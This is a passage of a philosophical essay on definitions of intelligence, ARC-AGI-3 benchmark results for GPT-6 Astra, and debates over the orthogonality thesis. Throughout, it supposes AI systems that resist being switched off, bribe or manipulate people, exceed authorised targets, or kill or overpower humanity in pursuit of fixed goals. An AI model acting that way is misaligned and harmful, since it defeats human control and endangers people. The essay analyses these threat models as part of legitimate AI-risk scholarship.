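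Chollet wants a definition of intelligence that will guide research, and does not claim that his is the "one true" definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

The proposal also leaves out the system's motives. Chollet assumes that the system's goal is to generate highly skilled programs, and writes that he does "not attempt to model why" it should pursue that goal. Each task has its own scoring rule, so a brilliant learner that didn't care about the score could look like a poor one. Legg and Hutter's formula could underrate a capable agent with its own goals in the same way.

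### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Chollet's paper included a set of puzzles, the first in a series of tests that the organisation ARC Prize now runs. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The test uses the number of actions as a measure of experience, so a player who needs fewer actions has learned the game more efficiently.

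In early September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for OpenAI's new flagship model. Each set used a different harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and passes the model's actions back. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The table gives each run's score and cost at three levels of reasoning effort.

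| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that a widely repeated comparison mixed harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

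OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that memory made a large difference. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

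A score therefore depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with its memory. ARC Prize has a good reason to report the Standard result, which compares models from different companies under the same conditions. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows results from both harnesses. A prediction of what Astra will do should account for the memory and tools it will have in use. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but says it uses these memory settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

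Tools make the boundary harder to draw. In another set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. An engineer who assessed only the model would leave out tools that the model could make.

These results also differ depending on which kind of efficiency is measured. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in action efficiency even after machines could finish the games. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called the model a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns.

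Astra does much worse on energy. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra's run cost $17,332, which would cover the brain's energy for about 26 million games. The comparison is rough because the price of running a model covers much more than electricity, but the gap is too large for that to matter. The same money would have paid human testers for about 1,350 attempts, before bonuses.

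The action count also starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training. Chollet's definition takes earlier knowledge into account, and he argued that systems with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes should not take it. ARC Prize tries to limit the problem by using unfamiliar games that require only basic ideas, such as those about objects and space. Human players bring years of experience too. The results are strong evidence that Astra can learn new games of this kind in very few moves, but weaker evidence that it has used all its experience efficiently. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

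### The meaning that the argument about goals needs

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will reach the airport, because your friend wants to take you there and knows how. This kind of prediction relies on what an agent wants and how effective it is at getting it. It holds even if your friend wastes petrol or was slow to learn to drive.

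Effectiveness is also the relevant meaning in the argument about AI goals, for the same reason. The engineer wants to know whether a system that can bring about large effects will bring about good ones. A proof that all efficient learners have good goals would not cover a network that needed vast amounts of training data, runs on expensive hardware and no longer learns, though such a network might be extremely effective. Even if a critic is right that a system isn't really intelligent because its skill came from data and computing power, the system can still use that skill, so the criticism should not reassure her.

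She should therefore read "intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis as effectiveness with whatever resources the agent has. Resource efficiency and learning efficiency help her predict how that effectiveness will change. A system with high resource efficiency may spread quickly once its makers allow copies, and one that learns efficiently may soon be able to do things it couldn't do when she tested it.

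She would not learn the system's final goals from any of the three measures. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, but it uses the term to mean working out which states of a game to aim for, whatever the player's reason for wanting to win. OpenAI used a separate test of whether Astra would go beyond its authorised targets when it faced a difficult or impossible task.

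## The view that intelligence includes judging one's goals

An agent can be highly effective without wanting anything worthwhile, and many philosophers think that defining intelligence as effectiveness alone leaves out part of it. If a brilliant woman devoted her life to counting grains of sand, her friends would probably say that she had failed to think about whether this was worth doing.

A critic might only want to reserve the word "intelligent" for agents who judge their ends well. Armstrong can concede this, since he preferred a different word. A more serious objection is that no agent can be very good at choosing means without also judging ends well and acting on that judgement. If this is true, effectiveness is evidence of good goals. The best support for this objection comes from Kant, Parfit, Gewirth and Korsgaard, although they wrote about people rather than machines.

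### Kant and Parfit on reasons for ends

Kant distinguished two kinds of "ought". A hypothetical imperative depends on what an agent wants, such as "If you want the parcels there by noon, send the van now." A categorical imperative applies whatever the agent wants. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* quotes two of Kant's versions of the categorical imperative. One is to act only on a principle that we could also will as a law for everyone. The other is to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means, which gives every rational agent an end that it did not choose.

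The argument for the universal law runs roughly as follows.

1. A rational agent acts for reasons.
2. Whatever is a reason for one rational agent is a reason for any other in the same position.
3. A rational agent therefore can't consistently act on a principle that it could not accept as a law for everyone.

Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he doesn't intend to. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and his trick would stop working.

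A defender of the goal-achievement definition can resist the conclusion. The borrower's plan would fail in a world where everyone lied, but he doesn't live in that world, and a good planner would know it. A sand-counting AI could likewise agree that any agent who wanted to count sand would have the same reason to do so, and carry on counting. Kant could call both irrational without denying that they were skilful, because he thought reason demanded more than skill. On Korsgaard's reading in *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), Kant sometimes appears to believe that prudence governs the conduct of wicked people all the time.

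Parfit argued more directly that some facts give us reasons whatever we want. For example, the fact that an experience would be agony gives us a reason to want to avoid it. On his view, a fully rational agent responds to such reasons, so someone who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays is irrational. A defender of the instrumental definition can accept all of this and still say, as Bostrom does, that this person plans well.

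Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, calls this reply a "dubious definitional game". He suspects that great skill at prediction and planning would itself make such indifference impossible to sustain, because the indifference would clash with the agent's other desires or its beliefs about its own future. He admits that this is hard to assess in the abstract and that we may not know until somebody builds such an agent.

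Danaher is probably right about some combinations of goals. Consistency can rule out goals that conflict with one another, though not a single pointless goal. Suppose a machine wants to pile up sand on weekdays and scatter the piles on Sundays. If it plans well, it will notice the wasted effort and have a reason to do something about it. But it could solve the problem by only piling or only scattering, and its skill at planning would give it no reason to take up medicine instead.

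### Gewirth's argument from agency

Gewirth tried to reach morality from the bare fact that an agent acts for a purpose. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gives the main steps, which an agent is meant to accept one after another:

1. I do something voluntarily, for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
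4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Other agents who act for purposes have a right to theirs.

An agent that then refuses to respect the rights of others contradicts itself, because it claims a right on grounds that apply equally to them. Gewirth defended this argument over 380 pages, and much of the later debate is about whether he succeeded.

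An agent that is intelligent by the goal-achievement definition has no reason to resist the first four steps. Kornai compares freedom and well-being to the instrumental goals that Bostrom and Omohundro expect in almost any advanced AI. The difficulty comes when the agent moves from needing something to having a right to it. Suppose the van dispatcher and a rival courier both need the only loading bay in a street. She can want the bay and race to get there without believing that her rival owes it to her. If she claims no right to the bay, she doesn't have to grant him one. She can still accept the general version of her own belief, that every courier has a reason to try for the bay.

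Gewirth anticipated agents who deny that anyone has rights. He answered that an agent that must have its freedom can't also accept that others may take it away. But accepting this could mean either being indifferent to whether they do or believing that they would do no wrong. A goalkeeper does all she can to keep the ball out, yet she doesn't think the striker does wrong by shooting. Similarly, a sand-counting AI could have every reason to stop people from switching it off, but it wouldn't need to believe that they were violating its rights.

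### Kornai's proposed proof

Kornai wants to replace the philosophical dispute with a proof that a computer can check. He estimates that protection against an existential threat would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The most precise measurements in physics are accurate to only about 12 digits, so he looks for a guarantee in mathematics, where some limits apply to every agent. For example, no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is. He thinks that if Gewirth's argument were shown to be free of error, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for every AI able to follow it.

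The checking would be a large job. Fifteen people, many of them part-time, took six years to turn Walter Feit and John Thompson's 255-page proof of a theorem in group theory into a form that a computer could verify. Philosophers write less exactly than mathematicians. Gewirth also assumed agents with unlimited time to reason, but Kornai points out that many real moral conflicts arise because people have to act before they can think through the consequences.

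Even a perfect proof would not constrain an AI the way geometry does. An agent that tries to square the circle will fail, but one that tries to violate somebody's rights may succeed, and the proof would show only that it had contradicted itself. Kornai acknowledges this problem. He describes the pain of contradiction as relatively mild, and cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can happily keep his old belief.

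As a tentative solution, Kornai proposes a further theorem, that no system of logic could prove more than a rival system unless it also proved Gewirth's conclusion. Kornai's idea is that AIs that respected the conclusion would then have an evolutionary advantage. This doesn't seem to follow, because the advantage would come from being able to prove more. An AI might prove Gewirth's conclusion, use it to predict how principled agents will behave, and ignore it when making its own decisions.

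The AI would also have to recognise people as agents. People deny that goldfish have purposes worth respecting, and they have often excused cruelty to other people by declaring them subhuman. Kornai worries that an AI might dismiss us in the same way. He suggests, among other things, building this recognition in and making the AI value it highly. That may be a good idea, but it requires the engineer to design the system's goals, which she hoped the proof would make unnecessary.

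### Korsgaard on dropping an end

Most philosophers accept that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but they disagree about whether it requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asks why reason requires even that. She concludes that we can't be required to take the means to our ends unless there are also ends we are required to have.

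Suppose the dispatcher intends to deliver ten parcels by noon, which requires sending the van now, but she goes on drinking her coffee. If she still intends to deliver them by noon, she is being irrational. She can resolve this by sending the van or by deciding that noon doesn't matter. If nothing requires her to keep the goal, dropping it is as good as sending the van. She could then drop any goal whenever the means became tiresome, and instrumental reason would never require her to do anything she didn't feel like doing.

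The argument's first premise is that a principle can guide an agent only if she could break it. The second is that if her ends are simply whatever she wants most at the moment, she can't break the principle of taking the means to her ends, because each apparent failure shows that she wanted something else more. It follows that the principle can guide her only if she has some reason to keep an end when her wants change.

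Korsgaard distinguishes violating the instrumental principle from acting on a mistaken belief. Someone who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has a false belief but is not being irrational. If people failed to take the means to their ends only because of false beliefs, the principle would only describe how people's beliefs affect what they do. Telling a friend that she ought to see a dentist would then be a prediction about what she would do if she understood her teeth better.

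Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, largely agrees that a principle nobody could break would be trivial. He blames the habit of defining people's preferences as whatever they choose. He imagines a man called Arnold at a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays for the Jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the pool, then the Jacuzzi again. He is enjoying his evening, but his choices look like those of someone a trader could exploit, who would pay to swap each thing for the next and end up where he started. Behaviour alone can't distinguish the two cases, so anyone who defines preferences by behaviour can never show that an agent acted against them.

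The goal-achievement definition has to avoid this mistake too, or the stone at the bottom of the pond will count as perfectly successful. But its defender can resist Korsgaard, because the definition doesn't have to give an agent a *reason* to keep its goal. Korsgaard wants to know why an agent ought to take the means to its end. An engineer can measure how effective an agent is without claiming anything about what it ought to do, just as someone can time a runner without thinking that anyone ought to run.

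*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* treats the question of what would achieve an end as a theoretical question about what is the case. A system could be excellent at answering it without having any end that binds it. To achieve much, the system would also have to act on its answers and persist, but its design alone might make it persist. A thermostat keeps the same target temperature when heating becomes expensive, and nobody thinks it has a reason to do so.

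Korsgaard has a better case when an agent's ends conflict. If the dispatcher wants punctual deliveries and rested drivers but can't have both, she can't decide which to put first just by following the rule that she should take the means to her ends. She could aim for the greatest total satisfaction, but Korsgaard argues that this is a further end, one that assumes a particular view of what is good for a person. Expected utility theorists usually treat the trade-off as part of the agent's preferences. This works for a machine that starts with a complete set of weights for its ends, but an agent that has to work out those weights as it goes must judge its ends to some extent in order to plan.

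That kind of judging need not be moral. A burglar can think carefully about how much money is worth the risk of prison, and revise his ambitions, without considering his victims. Korsgaard connects judging one's goals to morality through a Kantian account in which both instrumental and moral reason get their authority from the agent's autonomy. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, she holds that rational agents confer value on the projects they take up. If my projects have value because a rational agent chose them, so presumably do yours. The defender can reply, much as the dispatcher did to Gewirth, that an agent can pursue a project without thinking that choosing it made it valuable to anyone else, or valuable at all.

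### Whether Bostrom needs Hume

An agent might also acquire good goals more directly, if it came to hold moral beliefs that changed what it wanted. In the argument Danaher sets out, more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones. Accurate moral beliefs motivate the agents who hold them and forbid certain goals. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

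Hume's theory of motivation would block this argument. Bostrom welcomes the theory's support for the orthogonality thesis but says the thesis doesn't depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong.

An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. Danaher doubts this because he thinks a moral belief would supply a decisive reason to act. But people are not always moved by decisive reasons. For example, a smoker can be sure she has a decisive reason to stop and still light another cigarette.

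Alternatively, high intelligence might not bring motivating moral beliefs with it. Danaher objects that an agent can't be good at planning without accurate beliefs about the world. It does need accurate beliefs about the things its plans depend on, but a con artist's plans seem to depend on what people *think* is wrong, not on what is actually wrong. Some moral realists would disagree, because they think moral facts help explain events. If injustice itself causes revolts, an AI with no beliefs about injustice might fail to see a revolt coming.

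Finally, Bostrom suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. Danaher rightly objects that this merely restates the thesis, since Bostrom adds the condition that the system could be made to pursue any given goal. The suggestion is a useful warning against applying theories of human motivation to every possible mind, but it isn't evidence that such a system could exist.

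Bostrom needs only one of the three to work. But a critic who thinks moral beliefs usually override other motives could accept all three and still expect most intelligent machines to be good.

Danaher also points out that reflection might not improve an agent's goals. Education encourages people to question their assumptions, including those about what is worth doing. If nihilism is true and becomes more obvious with intelligence, a very intelligent agent would see that no goal is rationally required, and it "could do pretty much anything". Anyone who expects reflection to improve an agent's goals has to assume that there are facts about what is worth doing, which the agent could discover.

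### The Moral Realism Tall Order

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what would have to be true for intelligence to guarantee moral behaviour. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order:

- Moral realism: objective moral truths exist.
- Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are. (Philosophers more often use this name for the view that moral judgements express beliefs.)
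- Moral internalism: an agent that knows these truths is compelled to act on them.

Häggström considers a superintelligent AI that wants only to win at the board game Go and has worked out that killing all humans would improve its chances. If someone points out that this would break the Ten Commandments, the AI can agree, since that is a fact about the Commandments, and reply that it cares only about Go.

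Intelligence guarantees good behaviour only if moral truths exist, the AI can discover them, and it has to act on them once it does. If there are no moral truths, all the AI can learn about morality is what various people and traditions value, and it can disregard those values as it disregarded the Commandments. If moral truths exist but the AI can't discover them, they can't influence it. And if it discovers them but doesn't have to act on them, it may treat them as irrelevant to Go.

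Philosophers are divided on both moral realism and internalism. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured its opposite, externalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely to be externalists, so the true figure is presumably lower. A survey can't settle whether a theory is true, but an engineer would be unwise to rely heavily on a combination of views that most of the experts probably reject.

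The internalism that the Tall Order requires is also stronger than the usual kind. Many internalists hold only that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation, which a strong desire to win at Go could outweigh. Others think it motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but admits that, if true, it would undermine part of his own case. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and must instead have wanted to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals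 are possible, and the Tall Order implies that they are not.

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström also describes positions between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. An AI's goal might change as the AI reflects, and eventually settle. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on almost any goal, while under the Tall Order it could settle only on the one that morality prescribes. In an intermediate case, there might be a few dozen possible final goals, some good and some terrible. The engineer would then have less freedom to choose the final goal, and her main task would be to give the system a starting goal that leads to a good one.

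### An AI that only talks about morality

Dung argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't stop a superintelligence from behaving badly. He considers an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice but feels no inclination to do what she says is right. Externalists cite such people as proof that someone can judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it.

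Internalists don't usually deny that there could be a professor like this, only that she is making real moral judgements. On their view, when she says that lying is wrong, she may only mean that other people call it wrong, or she may not fully grasp the concept of wrongness. Dung points out that if an AI announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that the announcement wasn't a sincere moral judgement, which he says "is not comforting."

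A believer in the Tall Order could reply that this AI lacks some moral knowledge, and so is less intelligent than we supposed. But the professor's papers are excellent, and the AI may predict and plan as well as any machine could. Unless grasping moral concepts "fully" improves performance at some other task, an AI's failure to do so won't protect anyone.

### What the moral truths would have to be

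Even if the whole Tall Order is true, and every sufficiently intelligent machine does what morality requires, humans might not survive. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent AI would have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter into "hedonium", Bostrom's term for whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are far from the most efficient arrangement, so the AI would turn our atoms into hedonium too.

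Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the machines would leave us the Milky Way and convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies. This could work only if we could choose the machines' values. Under the Tall Order we could not, and a machine obliged to maximise pleasure would presumably convert the Milky Way too.

We would fare better under Gewirth's principle, which gives every purposive agent a right to well-being, provided the AI recognised us as agents. Anyone who expects intelligence to keep humans safe therefore needs a further premise about what morality contains. Suppose such a person is 80% confident in each of four claims, given the ones before it: moral truths exist, an intelligent machine could learn them, it would have to act on them, and they protect us. Their confidence in all four together should be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Dung adds that if morality did favour our extinction,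 we probably ought not to resist, but even someone who agrees would want to know whether it does before switching the machine on.

Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI but doesn't remove it, because nobody can be certain that the Tall Order is true. He thinks the remaining risk is not small, and puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%.

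### Whether moral ability comes with other abilities

Some critics think that moral and intellectual abilities develop together, whether or not internalism is true. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. The philosopher Peter Railton develops the idea more systematically, suggesting that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an engineer might not be able to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

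Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and goals, not intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence that reasoned very well about morality could still want only paperclips, and it would normally have the instrumental reason Bostrom described for keeping that goal. Fox and Shulman (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. They considered whether intelligent machines might behave well because it benefited them, because they had lasting benevolent dispositions, or because they came to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each of these insufficient or unlikely unless someone deliberately designed for it.

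People, however, do seem to revise their final goals after thinking about them, so Dung has to explain why machines would be different. He suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. This isn't very convincing. Hunger strikers override the drive for food for the sake of a cause, and if only unrevisable drives count as final goals, it is true by definition that people don't revise them. He also suggests that training gives an AI its goals independently of its reasoning, which may not be true of people. He points out that developers can train a system to pursue almost any score in a video game, including a badly chosen one, but he leaves open whether they could train a system with much wider abilities in the same way.

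The distinction between reasoning and goals weakens Railton's suggestion less than Dung thinks. Railton is talking about responsiveness to moral considerations, which requires more than being good at writing about them. Dung accepts that if this responsiveness usually came with high intelligence, an immoral superintelligence could be possible but very unlikely, which would weaken the argument for AI risk. The evidence from psychopaths and physicists does not settle whether the two usually go together in machines because, like the link between IQ and law-abidingness, it is only about people. Heisenberg's politics also did not make his physics worse. Dung says that to show the connection holds for machines, a critic would have to find a problem-solving ability that a system couldn't have or learn without already having particular final goals.

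## Whether the argument for AI risk uses one meaning of intelligence

The ordinary idea of human intelligence seems to include the ability to judge one's goals, and the goal-achievement definition leaves that ability out. Writers can use "intelligence" in either sense if they are consistent. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for AI risk uses both. If they are right, its premises could all be true without supporting its conclusion.

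### The two premises

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

The first premise is called the singularity claim, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The singularity claim is traced to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

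Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but in different senses of "intelligence". People who find Good's story plausible are imagining a mind like ours that is better at everything, which is general intelligence. People who find the orthogonality thesis plausible are imagining skill at finding means to a given goal, which is instrumental intelligence. An engineer supplies the goal, and it stays the same however good the system becomes at reaching it. With the two senses made explicit, the premises are:

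1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.

The second premise now tells us nothing about the goals of the AI in the first, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Why a part cannot stand in for the whole

A defender of the argument might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. A machine that is better than us at everything is also better at choosing means, so the orthogonality thesis should apply to it.

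Even if planning skill is compatible with almost any goal, general intelligence may not be, because it may include other abilities that rule out some of those goals. Similarly, an engine of almost any power can go into a vehicle with two seats, but a bus can't have only two seats, even though it has an engine, because carrying many passengers is part of being a bus. A defender of the argument for AI risk has to show that the other abilities in general intelligence leave dangerous goals possible.

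Müller and Cannon argue that someone brought up to count sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop, so a machine much more intelligent than people should be able to do the same. They consider four objections. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect on their goals but never revise them, or might revise them without acting on the result. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

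That is true of people, but it shows only that reflection *can* change the goals of a generally intelligent agent. To remove the danger, it would have to change every dangerous goal of every such agent. Armstrong describes how widely human motives vary, citing saints, firefighters, serial killers and the many people who once enjoyed public executions. He expects that if we could build a human-level AI, we could give it any goal that some human has had. Müller and Cannon could answer that most spectators at executions never thought very hard about what they were watching. The variety of human motives therefore doesn't show what a far more reflective mind would want.

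### Three conceptions in Bostrom's book

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) makes a similar criticism of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Fodor identifies three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. For each conception, he estimates the likelihood of four things that Bostrom's argument relies on.

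| Outcome | Human range of abilities | Single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the skills needed to take control | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that stay the same | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four outcomes likely. Fodor calls his estimates vague and subjective, and several of them are open to question.

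The estimates of how fast a machine could improve itself depend on whether intelligence is a single quantity. If it is, and a machine improves itself at a rate proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, no single quantity can grow this way. One commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. For example, better programming might speed up its work on chip design, and better chips might speed up its programming. The argument for risk also doesn't require fast improvement, since a machine that improved slowly could still end up beyond anyone's control.

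The skills needed to take control include strategy, hacking, scientific research and manipulating people. Fodor thinks means-ends reasoning helps with these skills but that they require much more. That is true of a system that plans well only in a few settings. But manipulating people depends largely on predicting how they will respond, and a system that was excellent at prediction in general would be excellent at predicting people.

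His most important estimate is that a machine with the full human range of abilities is highly unlikely to have absurd goals. He finds it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent skilled at pondering moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry, forming friendships and examining its own desires would go on believing that it had reason to pursue only paperclips. The same commenter pointed out that a person can have a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skill, and still have appalling aims. An AI might also adopt a terrible goal after careful thought. For instance, it might conclude that existence does more harm than good and set out to end all life.

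Armstrong uses two of these conceptions. His general criterion for intelligence is success at achieving goals, but his human-level AI must match an average human at any task, or at least any task that someone could do over the internet. His examples include composing ironic limericks and debating religion in politics, so such an AI must be able to discuss what is worth doing about as well as most people can.

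Whether this undermines his defence of the orthogonality thesis depends on what counts as a task. Persuading a stranger by email to abandon a pointless ambition would count, and a machine could do it well in the service of almost any goal. But a machine told to abandon its own pointless ambition may keep it because of its goals, not because it lacks some ability. If Armstrong counted this as a task, then by definition no human-level AI could keep a pointless goal. His examples are all things a machine could do and other people could judge, so he probably didn't mean to include it. If so, his two definitions are compatible.

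### The foot soldier and the general

A defender could also try using instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that instrumental superintelligence is possible, and point out that it already exists in a narrow form. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero play Go better than any human, yet they endanger nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

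Omohundro imagined a chess computer that looks beyond the board. It calculates that it would win more often if it had more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no risk of being switched off. It might then study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that the safest course was to kill everyone. Müller and Cannon say that such a machine can widen its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant to its problem.

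Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and the kind of problem he faces hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle develops. She decides which objectives matter now, and may realise that she should lose this battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that only an AI that could think like the general would pose an existential risk. They ask why an AI that can widen its view of the problem that far would stop before it saw that reflecting on its goals is relevant. They conclude that instrumental intelligence broad enough to be dangerous has become general intelligence.

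The example of the general suggests that a wider frame gives an agent more facts to consider, but that the agent's goals affect which of those facts it treats as reasons to act. The general changes her mind about which battles to fight, but she still wants to win the war, and retreat is relevant because it may help her win. She may also consider whether the war is just, because soldiers and allies abandon unjust wars. If she resigns because the war is unjust, she cares about something besides winning.

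The same is true of another of their examples. An adult who plays chess with a small child may lose on purpose because he sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. But he already cares about the child's enjoyment, and an agent that didn't care could notice that the child was miserable and keep winning.

"General" can mean that an ability works in many kinds of situation, which is breadth, or that it includes examining one's own goals. Müller and Cannon treat these as if they came together. A Go program is harmless because it lacks breadth. Legg and Hutter's informal definition requires breadth but does not require an agent to examine its goals. A machine would need breadth to escape human control, but it isn't obvious that it would also need to examine its goals.

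Dung points out that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important areas, without surpassing us at everything. A machine that excelled at hacking, persuasion and weapons research could be extremely dangerous even if it wrote bad poetry and had no moral insight. Ethics comes into the argument partly because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest. A defender of the argument who needs to show only that people couldn't stop an AI can do without that definition.

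### What the Go machine can think

Müller and Cannon press their objection by imagining AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program with instrumental superintelligence. They list thoughts that people who worry about AI risk expect it to have, including these:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances.

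They then list thoughts that such a machine is apparently unable to have:

- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.

These would be very strange limits on what a machine could think. To bribe its opponent, AlphaGo+++ would have to convince her that she would get the money if she lost. It could hardly do that without understanding promises and why people trust them.

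Häggström replies that the machine could consider every thought on both lists, because a superintelligent machine can think about anything that people can. But considering a claim doesn't mean accepting it, and greater intelligence can make acceptance less likely. For example, a very intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that it is.

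He then argues that the machine would reject the claim about promises because the claim is false from its point of view. To an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so keeping a promise is no better than breaking it if other things, including the number of wins, are equal.

This part of his reply is less convincing. People who say that it is better to keep a promise don't usually mean that it helps them get what they want. A machine that took every moral claim to be about Go would have misunderstood them, and a superintelligent machine presumably wouldn't make that mistake. Häggström anticipates this complaint, which leads him to the Moral Realism Tall Order, the set of assumptions under which moral truths would compel any sufficiently intelligent agent to obey them.

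A simpler reply is that the machine could accept that keeping promises is morally better and break them anyway, as people often do. Müller and Cannon ask which thoughts the machine can have. That question concerns whether the machine can consider the moral claim, or at most whether it can also accept it, but people's safety depends on whether the machine acts on it.

Müller and Cannon say that the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation needs a good deal of support. They wonder whether a superintelligent AI could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. But AlphaGo+++ is motivated to win. They also point out that a defender of the argument for AI risk who assumes that the AI lacks moral motivation no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That thesis allows an intelligent agent to have almost any goal, but the argument needs only the weaker claim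 that a very capable AI could have a dangerous one.

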